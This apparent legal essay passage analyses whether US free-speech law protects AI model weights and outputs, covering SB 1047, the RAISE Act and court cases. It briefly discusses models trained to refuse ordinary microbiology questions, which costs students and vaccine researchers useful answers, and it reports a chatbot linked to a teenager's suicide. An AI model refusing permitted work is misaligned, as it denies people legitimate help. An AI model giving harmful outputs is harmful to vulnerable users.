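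The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, is the most useful to a state. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program called DeCSS that decrypts DVDs. Film studios sued him under a federal law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit (2001) agreed that code can be speech, even when it is very hard to read, and said that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English.

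But the court treated a working program as a mixture of speech and function, because a program can act at the click of a mouse, while a recipe does nothing until somebody reads it and cooks. The order against Corley applied to DeCSS because the program could unlock DVDs, regardless of what it might teach a programmer. The court compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, even if some of the keys have a slogan on them. It found the order content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. The government could have punished illegal copying instead, but under this test it did not have to choose the least restrictive method.

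The common slogan "code is speech" leaves out most of what the judges said in these cases. As Rozenshtein puts it, *Bernstein* shows only that something can be code and still be speech. A court must also ask whether the particular code communicates anything, and whether the law regulates what the code communicates or what it does.

He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticized *Junger*. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to somebody and let them take it apart. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech about itself, and the First Amendment would cover all conduct.

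### Rozenshtein's argument about weights

Rozenshtein's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Code is speech when people use it as they use language, equations or musical notation, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one.
2. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run a model, and rarely to convey ideas to each other.
3. People cannot read weights. A typical model has billions of them, and even an expert has to run the model or analyze it with other software to learn anything.
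4. So distributing weights is generally not speech.

He illustrates the third step by printing a toy model's weights next to the short program that defines the model. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but the weights are a list of decimals that mean nothing to a human reader.

The weighing in the first step is hard to reconcile with *Junger*, where the appeals court reversed the trial judge for letting the function of source code overshadow its expression. Rozenshtein can reply that source code had a substantial expressive role, while weights have almost none. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step.

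The second step is probably true of most people who download a model. It's less true of interpretability researchers, who study how models work by examining their weights and internal calculations, and who publish models so that others can repeat their experiments. Bernstein won before the Ninth Circuit panel with evidence about what cryptographers did, and these researchers could try to gather similar evidence. They could also answer the suggestion that people can use models through a company's website, because a website doesn't let them inspect the weights.

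Even so, Kerr's padlock is a problem for them. A researcher who shares weights for study hands over the object of study, like a biologist who mails a colleague a sample. A paper about the experiment is plainly speech, but it's much less clear that the sample is.

Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are scientific data, since they are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data. Scientific data, such as seismograph readings, may have First Amendment protection even when nobody can read it in raw form. He answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and only rarely as a description of the world.

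He allows two exceptions. The first protects the users of a model. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because nobody reads the object code on the disc, and a limit on releasing weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He thinks this exception is small, because most users don't need the weights. They use closed models or reach a model through the cloud.

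The second exception covers a person who distributes weights to make a statement, for example to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government would still win if it met the O'Brien test, as it did in United States v. O'Brien.

The exception for users could be larger than Rozenshtein suggests. Some people run models on their own machines because they don't want a company to see their questions or refuse to answer them. Telling them to use a cloud service is a bit like telling a reader to use a library that records every page she reads. The availability of cloud services would help the state under intermediate scrutiny, where courts consider other channels of communication, but it doesn't show that the users have no speech interest.

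### Whether SB 1047 regulated what weights do

On June 7, 2024, Salib and two colleagues applied this argument to the May text of SB 1047. They disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the First Amendment objection was weak.

They also argued that no person writes weights, because a training process produces them, and that nobody can read them. Leading experts needed months to begin to understand one medium-sized model. They concluded that weights fail the test that flag burning passed in *Texas v. Johnson*, because a file of several hundred billion numbers normally carries no message that anyone meant to convey or would understand.

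They next argue that even if weights have some expressive content, the bill restricted their release because they give people dangerous capabilities, not because of what they express. They write that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions, even on source code. *Corley* is good support for this, but *Bernstein* and *Junger* are not, since Bernstein won before the panel and the Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

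A court that followed *Corley* would apply the O'Brien test, and the three authors think that SB 1047 would pass each part of it:

- **Important interest.** The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties and similarly grievous harm. The Supreme Court has accepted much smaller interests, including access to broadcast television and the prevention of petty crime.
- **Unrelated to suppressing expression.** The bill applied to a model because of its hazardous capabilities, whatever views the model or its developer might express.
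- **No greater burden than necessary.** It restricted release only when a developer of a very large model could not certify that the model was safe enough.

They also describe versions of the law that might fail. California could not reject every certificate without reading it, or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet. But a standard could be valid even if it stopped a release entirely. If testers got a model to design a new biological weapon and the developer had no reliable way to prevent this, the developer might have to shelve the model until safety methods improved. The authors compare this to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

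The comparison with a fire ban is imperfect. A fire ban covers campfires, garden waste and effigies alike, so it is unlikely to be aimed at speech. SB 1047 singled out frontier models, which many people use to write, and courts have been suspicious of laws that single out the tools of expression. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. California would answer that it singled out frontier models because of their danger. That may well be enough, but the state would have to support the claim with evidence.

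Salib and his co-authors give little attention to evidence and treat the interest in avoiding catastrophe as obvious. The Sixth Circuit, quoting the Supreme Court, said in *Junger* that even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are real and that the regulation will reduce them directly and materially. California would have had to show that open release of a covered model could plausibly lead to a disaster, and that the bill would have made one less likely.

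*Corley* also differs from a case about weights in two ways that help a challenger. First, DeCSS only unlocked DVDs, while a frontier model has an enormous number of lawful uses and a few dangerous ones, so a ban on releasing the model's weights would burden far more innocent activity for each harm it prevented. Second, DeCSS unlocked a disc whether or not its user understood how, while the harm from a model may depend on what its user learns from it.

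Some of the harms in SB 1047 work in the same way, such as a model that carries out a cyberattack itself. Others depend on a person reading what the model writes. If a model gives a terrorist usable directions for making a pathogen, its dangerous function is to convey information, so a challenger would say that California can't defend the limit on weights as a rule about function. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein reply that a model's outputs are generally not anyone's protected expression, which Salib argues at length in his article on AI outputs. So the defense of the limit depends partly on this theory about outputs, at least for the weapons provisions.

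The O'Brien argument applies fairly well to the August text of SB 1047. The bar on release still depended on the harm that a model might cause, and the bill excluded harm from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere, which narrows the burden on speech. The part of the argument that relies on the certificate no longer applies, because the June amendments removed that option.

### Paradis's case for strict scrutiny

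The main reply came on July 26, 2024, in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, by Michel Paradis, a lawyer at Steptoe who also teaches at Columbia Law School. Paradis (2024) mentions SB 1047 as one of several laws and proposals that target AI models. He quotes the phrase "hazardous capabilities" from the bill's spring text but does not examine the bill's duties one by one. His argument covers only language models, and he assumes that a protein-folding model would get the same protection as scientific data.

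Paradis distinguishes algorithms from weights. Algorithms are the instructions that a computer carries out, and courts usually review limits on distributing them under the O'Brien test. He regards weights as the data on which the algorithms work. A language model's weights encode a huge collection of human writing, which is the most ordinary kind of speech, and people choose what goes into that collection and how much each part counts. He concludes that a model deserves at least as much protection as the writing and the editorial choices that went into it.

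He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) for the point about editorial choice. The Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back to the lower courts, but it also explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds on Facebook and YouTube. It said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts, because speech includes "a curated compilation of speech originally created by others." The Court drew on earlier cases about a newspaper that refused to print a candidate's reply and parade organizers who excluded a group whose message they did not want.

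Paradis argues that weights can be speech even though nobody can read them, because nearly all digital speech is unreadable until software decodes it, including the marks on a CD and the pulses in a fiber-optic cable. He concedes that a language model abstracts its source material far more than ordinary compression does, and that it doesn't usually convey one distinct idea. But he sees nothing in existing doctrine that makes either fact matter. The First Amendment protects instrumental music, for example, which has no literal meaning.

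*Moody* supports the argument less well than Paradis suggests. Texas was forcing platforms to carry posts they wanted to leave out, which changed the compilation users saw. SB 1047 did not regulate what developers put in their training data. Paradis could fairly answer that a ban on selling an anthology burdens its editor even if the editor was free to choose the poems. But someone who buys the anthology reads the selected poems, and a Facebook user sees the selected posts, whereas a language model's user sees new text and normally never learns which documents the developer selected.

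Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five justices who joined the whole majority opinion, wrote separately about how much human choice lies behind an algorithm. In a passage reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), she says that the First Amendment protects a platform whose staff decide to exclude certain views and build an algorithm to find them. She was less sure about other cases, including an algorithm that shows users whatever it predicts they will like and a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. A developer that deliberately removes racist forums from its training data resembles the first platform, while one that collects most of the public internet and lets software filter it for quality is closer to the doubtful cases.

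*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), by a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reads *Moody* even more narrowly. According to McBrien, the Court signaled protection for curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines, and companies will have to show that their other choices are expressive. Under this reading, much of the work of preparing training data, such as deleting duplicates and broken web pages, would not obviously qualify for protection.

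Even if Paradis is right that a language model is a protected compilation, courts would not automatically apply strict scrutiny. They apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral limits on pure speech, as they did to limits on the volume of music in *Ward* and on cable companies' choice of channels in *Turner*. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court cited *Turner* as a case in which the government restricted editorial choice and won. A threshold of 10^26 computing operations does not depend on a model's content. For strict scrutiny, Paradis would also have to show that SB 1047 regulated models because of their content. His best evidence would be the parts of the bill about information on weapons, which he doesn't discuss.

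He does accept that the government can sometimes survive strict scrutiny, especially on national security, and thinks legislatures could regulate some algorithms or prohibit AI systems from producing instructions for making illegal drugs. Oddly, this means a state could more easily punish a dangerous answer than stop the release of the model weights that make it possible, although the weights are much harder to recall.

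### A photo, a game and a news channel

Three ordinary examples help to show which parts of the two arguments hold up.

A law against sharing photographs of police officers would clearly restrict speech, even though a phone stores each photograph as a compressed file that no person can read. Paradis is therefore right that people's inability to read weights can't settle the question by itself. *Corley*'s example of a novel written in ones and zeros supports him too. But decoding a photo gives back the picture that the photographer took, apart from some lost detail, while running a model gives different text for each prompt, and the developer usually doesn't know what that text will be. The photo comparison shows that an unreadable file can carry somebody's message, but it doesn't help identify the message in a file of weights.

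A compiled video game is closer to a model. It consists largely of instructions to a machine, it reacts to what the player does, and people don't buy it to read the code. The First Amendment still protects games, as the Supreme Court held when it ruled against California in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. So Rozenshtein's argument that weights are machine instructions isn't enough to show that the First Amendment doesn't protect them. His exception for users addresses this problem, but in making it he concedes that restricting an unreadable file can violate free speech rights because of what people do with the file.

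Salib and colleagues distinguish narrative games from frontier models. A game's designers choose a story they want players to experience, while a frontier model can produce almost anything, including statements that neither its developer nor its user believes. This distinction seems right about the developer's speech, but it doesn't eliminate the user's interest. The reason for the law also matters. California wanted to restrict games because of the violence they depicted. If a game also contained code that disabled hospital computers, the state could ban it for that reason, regardless of its plot.

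Paradis's strongest example is a model trained only on transcripts from Fox News, which would answer political questions very differently from one trained on MSNBC. Someone who built such a model to promote a point of view would be making an editorial choice, and people who used it would notice the slant. If a state banned the model for its politics, all of these authors would presumably call the ban unconstitutional. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say that courts should strike down a law barring AI systems from criticizing the government.

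SB 1047 would rarely have applied to that model, though. A channel that broadcast speech around the clock for 30 years, at 150 words a minute, would produce about 2.4 billion words. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in the same week as Paradis's article, on roughly 15 trillion words and word fragments. That is thousands of times as much text, yet the training used less than half of the computing power at which SB 1047 began to apply. A publisher could instead fine-tune a very large model on the transcripts. Whatever the resulting model's political slant, the August text would have covered it only if the fine-tuning was expensive, and would have barred its release only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

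The example therefore supports an as-applied challenge by an unusual developer much better than it supports a facial challenge. The curation argument is weakest for the models above the bill's threshold, which were general-purpose systems trained on enormous mixtures of text.

### Later papers and a ruling on gun files

Later writing mostly agrees with Rozenshtein about weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models but not the weights, because people write, read and discuss algorithms and study them in graduate courses, while nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one at a time. Paradis takes nearly the opposite view, that restrictions on weights get strict scrutiny and restrictions on algorithms usually get the O'Brien test. They disagree because Mark and Scher focus on what people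 use to communicate with each other, while Paradis focuses on what the file contains.

They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers even though its elevator shafts and foundations are functional. They also raise the objection that a language model's function is itself expressive, so function and expression may be impossible to separate. They reply that weights are statistical values that instruct a machine.

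Mark and Scher consider a hypothetical system of government approval for AI models rather than SB 1047. They think such a system could survive as a licensing scheme with procedural safeguards. They also misread an important part of *Bernstein*, writing that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code because it communicates with machines. The court expressed no opinion on object code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, describes the analysis as a starting point for future work (Mark 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*).

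Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion in their conference presentation, *Securing the Weights*. They argue that weights are predominantly functional, that people do not use them to communicate, and that distributing them is conduct. They are willing to recognize listeners' rights in a model's outputs but deny protection to the weights that produce them. As the video game shows, outputs and weights are hard to separate when a user needs the file to get the output. Trevino and Nikolich also cite security research that treats weights as valuable assets that someone might steal. The risk of theft is a good reason to guard weights, but it has little bearing on whether they are speech, since someone could also steal an unpublished novel.

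In the *Wisconsin Law Review*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that AI openness is a matter of degree, and that the law should treat the components of an AI system more precisely. Legislators who took that approach could limit the release of weights while leaving developers free to publish research papers and source code, which have the strongest claim to First Amendment protection.

The most important recent development is a lawsuit by Defense Distributed, which publishes computer files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. The company sued after New Jersey prohibited distributing such files to residents who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled for the state. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech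 Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not supplied enough facts to show that its own files were expressive. Judge Cheryl Ann Krause wrote for the court that purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use gets no protection. In April, the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*).

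This approach favors Rozenshtein's side, because a developer could not win by calling its weights code and citing *Bernstein*. It would have to show how people use the weights, or mean to use them, to express something. Researchers who publish small models for study might be able to show that, but a company that releases a frontier model mainly so that customers can build products with it would find it harder.

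The ruling does not bind courts in California or New York, and it may not last. In August 2026, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to review it, arguing that the Third Circuit had split from other appeals courts. They asked whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more," or only when there are further signs that it is expressive.

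## Whether safety limits on AI outputs restrict speech

SB 1047 would have required even developers that kept their weights private to control what their models wrote. It would have blocked the release of a frontier model if people could easily get it to write detailed instructions for a biological weapon. Salib and colleagues report that critics called this an unconstitutional limit on what an AI model may "say."

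SB 1047 and the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act barred risky releases without listing forbidden answers. To comply, a developer would have had to test whether its model gave real help with weapons capable of mass killing and, if it did, train the model to refuse, filter its answers or withhold it from release. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require only the safeguards against dangerous answers that a developer promises in its own framework.

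Some of the harms these bills cover have little to do with speech, even in the view of people who read the First Amendment broadly, such as Eugene Volokh, a law professor at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In a panel discussion, *AI Regulation and Free Speech* (Ohm, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), an audience member asked him about an AI agent that writes code to break into a computer system. Volokh answered that software writing and running code that no human reads is action, not speech, though he wasn't certain that courts would agree. On his view, a state would raise no free speech problem by stopping models from carrying out cyberattacks or committing crimes on their own. The dispute is about harms that depend on a person reading what the model writes, mainly those from help with weapons.

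### Whether anyone speaks through an output

Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, makes the fullest argument for the state. He teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The argument has six steps:

1. The First Amendment fully protects speech only when somebody with constitutional rights is communicating.
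2. Developers do not use a model's outputs to communicate their own thoughts.
3. Users generally don't either.
4. An AI system has no constitutional rights.
5. A company has only the speech rights of the people who make it up.
6. So outputs are nobody's protected speech, and courts should apply the weaker protections for listening and for tools that help people speak.

Several scholars had already disagreed with parts of this. According to Salib, Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo treated a bot's output as its programmer's speech, while Cass Sunstein saw generative AI as the user's tool. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton thought existing doctrine might even allow a sophisticated AI system its own speech rights.

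For the second step, Salib uses the same contrast with narrative games as in his joint article on SB 1047. His example is *Papers, Please*, where the player is a border officer in a totalitarian state. Its designer had to make sure that even the randomly generated scenes fit the game's message. But ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which probably nobody at OpenAI has ever thought about. Salib likens training a model to be polite or helpful to raising a child. A mother who teaches her daughter to be kind isn't speaking when the girl says she loves an aunt the mother can't stand.

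His example for users is a haiku about fettuccine alfredo that he requested from GPT-4. It mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. If asking for the poem made it his speech, the mistake would be his too. He accepts that a user who recites or posts a poem adopts it as her own speech. But a limit on what the model produces doesn't stop her from asking for something or publishing what she gets. He makes an exception for a user who tells a model to repeat her words exactly, and suggests safety laws could leave such cases out.

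FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target*, a post about bills on companion chatbots, makes a broader claim for users. It argues that choosing the words of a prompt is communication, so the First Amendment protects the exchange even when software writes the reply. The prompt is surely speech, but that doesn't make the reply the user's own speech, just as a librarian's answer isn't the speech of the visitor who asked the question.

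The fourth and fifth steps rest on settled rules. Foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, however valuable their ideas, and a federal appeals court said in 1983 that a talking cat had no such rights. The Supreme Court protected corporate political spending in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) because a corporation is an association of citizens. Salib concludes that a company can't acquire a speech right that none of the people behind it has.

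In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) disputes the second step. He is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that signed the coalition letter against the RAISE Act. Like Paradis, he treats the choice of training data as editorial, and he also applies this to the behavior a developer rewards and the guardrails it sets up. His example is Google's image generator, which produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. He argues that people blamed Google because they understood that the company had shaped the results, which it soon changed.

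An editor doesn't need to convey a single message to be protected, either. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade although they had let in groups with a mix of themes. Barthold adds that Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land. Barthold argues that if a human made some choice along the way, a court should ask only whether the end product is expressive.

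The Pollock comparison leaves out that the painter looked at the finished canvas and decided to exhibit it. Nobody at an AI company sees an answer before the user does. Barthold's test would also cover many automated products, since all of them involve some human choice.

However, part of Salib's argument is dated, because he wrote when developers had only crude ways of shaping a model's character. Barthold cites the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have. A developer that trains a model on such a document has a better claim to be expressing something.

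The claim that safety limits restrict a company's speech is weakest when the limits cover help with weapons. Barthold himself lists help with illegal weapons among what AI companies try to weed out. A company could hardly argue in court that an answer its own policies forbid was its message. It would have to argue instead that the law made its model refuse too much, or that users had a right to the answer.

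### How much protection listeners get

Barthold's main argument is that limits on AI outputs restrict the people who want to read them, even if the outputs have no speaker. He reads a long series of Supreme Court cases as protecting a right to receive information whatever its source. Rozenshtein, on the panel with Ohm and colleagues, expected judges to adopt some version of this theory because it spares them from deciding whether an AI model thinks or speaks. Salib agrees that people who read AI outputs have a First Amendment interest but thinks it is much weaker than a speaker's.

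Both sides rely on cases about foreign communists. Volokh and Barthold both draw on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The American readers won even though foreign governments may well have no First Amendment rights.

In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit to the United States. The Court recognized their interest but ruled for the government because the government had given a legitimate and genuine reason for keeping him out. Salib would apply the same standard to AI outputs. In a footnote, he reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing people to identify themselves as readers of communist material.

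Sunstein has objected that *Kleindienst* reflects the government's unusual power over immigration. Salib answers with two other cases. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the Court blocked the deportation of a foreign union organizer and said that freedom of speech extends to foreigners who live in the United States. Since *Kleindienst* also concerned immigration, Salib concludes that Mandel's hosts lost because Mandel had no speech rights. The second case, *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), did not concern immigration, and the Court let California refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners.

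This answer is weaker than it looks, because Salib is asking courts to apply a standard from border and prison cases to software that people use at home. Courts have long given the government more freedom to refuse entry than to deport somebody who already lives in the country, which would also explain why Bridges won and Mandel's hosts lost. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court treated *Kleindienst* as a rule about admitting foreigners. Judges also defer to prison officials, and the Court in *Pell* stressed that prisoners and journalists had other ways to communicate.

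Barthold's list of cases has the opposite problem, because most of them involved somebody with speech rights, such as a Jehovah's Witness handing out leaflets door to door. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court protected a man who kept obscene films at home, but it relied partly on the privacy of the home, as Barthold admits. He sets *Kleindienst* aside because he thinks it helps neither side. That leaves *Lamont* as his best authority, but the material in that case was political, so the Court had no reason to consider technical instructions that could help somebody kill thousands of people.

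Volokh also argues that blocking an AI model's output can interfere with listeners' own speech, because many people ask a model for a draft, such as a Facebook post, which they then edit and publish. This is a good argument against a law that stops models from writing political posts, but it gives little support to someone who wants weapon instructions.

### Whether a limit on outputs depends on content

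Salib instead treats AI outputs as tools for speech. People use AI models to fix grammar, suggest outlines and brainstorm. He also imagines a performance artist who wears an earpiece and for a month says only what a language model tells her to. Courts usually review limits on tools for speech under intermediate scrutiny.

The rule looks content-based because someone has to read an answer to know whether it helps with a weapon. Salib responds by citing *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986). Renton, Washington, restricted where adult movie theaters could open. The restriction depended on what the theaters showed, but the Court treated it as content-neutral because the city wanted to prevent crime in the surrounding area, not to suppress the ideas in the films. Salib argues that a limit on weapon instructions is likewise meant to prevent mass death.

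Rozenshtein suggested something similar on the panel with Ohm and colleagues, comparing an AI model to a typewriter. Volokh disagreed, saying that courts look at the reason for a restriction and don't give speech less protection because it needs a tool. He said a city can ban bullhorns outside a hospital, whatever people shout through them, but can't tax typewriters according to the messages people type. He could think of very few content-neutral reasons to regulate language models, and the one he gave was their electricity use, which could be taxed. When Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, asked about safety audits, he replied that the worry behind them is nearly always that the model will write something harmful.

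Volokh has the stronger argument about instructions. Weapon instructions are dangerous because of what they teach the reader, whereas the crime near Renton's theaters didn't depend on what the audience learned from the films.

A later Supreme Court case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), supports him. It concerned a federal ban on giving material support, including training and expert advice, to foreign terrorist groups. The government argued that the ban regulated conduct. The Court disagreed, because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the groups depended on what they wanted to say, and it applied a more demanding test than the one in *O'Brien*. It still upheld the ban, so a state's law could survive even if a court applied the more demanding test.

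### Three hypothetical laws

All of these writers would expect a court to strike down a state law that barred AI models from criticizing the government. Volokh and Barthold would see it as censoring a viewpoint that Americans have a right to read. Salib and colleagues regard AI models mainly as tools, but they reach the same result because a limit on a tool for speech needs a purpose unrelated to suppressing expression, and protecting officials from criticism isn't one.

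Salib's theory about listening gives less certain protection here. The statute in *Kleindienst* singled out people who advocated communism, and the Court let the government enforce it. A state that barred AI criticism of the army in wartime could say it was protecting soldiers. Salib doubts that *Kleindienst* extends that far and calls viewpoint-based limits "especially pernicious," but a reader would probably still prefer Barthold's rule.

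A ban on helping people make a dangerous pathogen is much closer to the purpose of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. Under Salib's approach, it easily survives, since the state has an excellent reason for it and people can still use the model for nearly everything else. Barthold doesn't discuss such a ban. Under his framework, it would be content-based and face strict scrutiny, which it might well survive because preventing a deliberate epidemic is about as compelling as a state's interest can be. Salib also thinks that a law limited to the most dangerous outputs could survive.

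The two approaches differ on whether a law can include a margin of safety. Because users keep finding prompts that get around a model's training, Salib argues, an effective law may also have to penalize help with less dangerous things, such as tear gas, as a sign that the safeguards are weak. He thinks strict scrutiny might not allow this margin. SB 1047 did not include one, because it covered only grave harms and excluded widely available information.

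A cautious developer might still create a safety margin by training its model to refuse ordinary questions about microbiology. In *Smith v. California* (1959), one of the stronger cases Barthold cites, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. Booksellers afraid of punishment would have stocked fewer lawful books, reducing the public's access to them. The August text of SB 1047 was milder because it used a reasonable care standard and limited large fines. Even so, students and vaccine researchers who had lost useful answers would be good witnesses for a challenger under either intermediate or strict scrutiny.

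The state would also need witnesses. Salib cites a 2023 experiment in which, within an hour, chatbots gave people information relevant to causing a pandemic. A court would want to know how much of that information those people could have found with a search engine. More recent tests of stronger models would be better evidence.

The choice of theory probably matters most for a rule against political bias. In July 2025, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to use only language models that are neutral and nonpartisan. Barthold thinks the order may be constitutional, because the government can control its own speech. A similar rule for every model would let officials decide which answers are slanted. Under his approach, the developer and its users could challenge that rule, and the developer could cite *Moody* on editorial choice.

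Under Salib's approach, the developer has no speech right in the outputs, so the case would depend on users' interests. He is unsure how strong those are. He writes that limits on bigoted outputs might survive if courts read *Kleindienst* broadly, but perhaps not if *Pell* is the normal standard. He finds the argument from tools more promising for the state, but still suggests that cautious legislators write general rules, such as a ban on threats of every kind, and regulate factual accuracy but not opinions.

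Enforcing a ban on political bias would require an official view of what a neutral answer about abortion looks like. That comes close to policing opinion, even though the ban is general in that it names no party.

Salib leaves developers one possible argument, that training a model on human ratings might be expressive, although he thinks it is more like a factory worker rejecting a defective brake part. A company that deliberately built a conservative or socialist model could argue that a bias rule punished that expressive act. This claim would be far stronger than any a developer could make against a rule about pathogens.

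### Dangerous instructions as less protected speech

Salib and colleagues offer a fallback argument in case a court decides that outputs are protected expression. They note that the Supreme Court lets governments restrict some speech that it considers very dangerous or of little value, such as speech integral to criminal conduct and speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. They write that SB 1047's hazardous capabilities would "almost certainly" fall into one of these categories.

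That seems too confident. Speech is integral to a crime when it helps carry the crime out, as when somebody hires a killer. Instructions can qualify. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Similarly, a federal statute on teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction applies only if the teacher intends the lesson to further a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one.

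A frontier developer normally has no such intent or knowledge. On the panel with Ohm and colleagues, Volokh gave the example of someone who asks an AI model which poisons are hard to detect in an autopsy. The person may be planning a murder, writing a novel, training as a medical examiner or just curious. To guess which, the company would have to study the user's earlier questions, and Volokh worried that the threat of liability would push companies to build psychological profiles of their users.

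The terrorism example also has limits. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld the ban on material support under demanding scrutiny, rather than treating such support as a category of unprotected speech. It stressed that the law covered only people who knowingly helped groups on an official list and worked in coordination with them. It deferred to Congress and the executive branch on foreign affairs, where California and New York have little authority, and declined to say that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic groups. SB 1047 would have covered help to anybody, including a lone American unknown to any government.

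Salib's own article also weakens the fallback. He writes that "it is a myth that low value speech is easy to regulate." A state that punishes threats must show that the speaker was at least reckless. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it shows that the speaker meant to incite imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. Salib argues that these tests make little sense for an AI model, which may have no intentions that a court could identify, and whose developer was usually trying to prevent the answer. The tests also fit badly with rules that apply before release, when no harm is imminent.

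Volokh suggested that courts might recognize an exception for speech that enables weapons of mass destruction, though he said there was very little case law on it. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to create new exceptions. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), it refused to create one for videos of animal cruelty just because their harm might outweigh their value, and looked instead for a long tradition of restricting such speech. A state could point to decades of laws keeping nuclear weapons information secret, but much of that law concerns government employees and classified information.

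Even a clear category of unprotected speech wouldn't settle a case about releasing a model. The book in *Smith* was obscene and had no First Amendment protection, but the bookseller still won because of the ordinance's effect on other books. The fallback would be most useful against a company that knowingly helped a terrorist. For a rule like SB 1047's, it would mainly help the state argue that the answers it wanted to prevent have little constitutional value.

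### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Florida was one of the first American judges to consider whether chatbot output is speech. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI after the suicide of her teenage son, who had talked at length with one of the platform's chatbots, which imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to Barthold, who strongly disapproves of the ruling, the company argued that AI-generated information involves the public's First Amendment rights whether or not the speaker has any. In May 2025, Conway refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

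Conway relied on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about platforms that leave decisions to an AI tool. Barthold objects that Barrett was only raising questions, and that *Hurley* doesn't require a human choice behind each part of an expressive product.

The ruling was narrower than either side suggests. Conway decided a motion to dismiss, before the parties had presented evidence, and said only that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights, which leaves the listener theory available. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and a trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts.

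Conway also did not adopt Salib's theory. He thinks AI outputs are so similar to speech that courts should often treat them as the speech of somebody without rights, which would still give listeners some protection. He criticizes Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, who argued in 2023 that outputs aren't speech because a language model only imitates the statistics of its training data. Conway's sentence about words strung together is closer to their view. If a court fully adopted that view, a state might need only a rational reason to limit what AI models write, and even a ban on models criticizing the government would be harder to challenge.

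Defamation suits have raised the question less directly. On the panel with Ohm and colleagues, Volokh described *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT falsely told a user that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a gun rights commentator, of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, which requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant was at fault, without having to decide whose speech the answer was.

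Barthold, writing in March 2026, cites no appeals court decision on chatbot output. He names two other 2025 rulings in which judges relied on Barrett's opinion, one from the Ninth Circuit and one from a North Carolina state court, but both concerned social media algorithms.

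## Whether conditions on release are prior restraints

A state can punish a company for releasing a dangerous model, or require it to get approval first. Courts are more suspicious of approval requirements for speech, even when the government could lawfully punish the same speech afterwards. If releasing a model counts as speech, whether a release rule is constitutional depends on its procedure as well as on how much it restricts.

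### Why courts distrust licenses for speech

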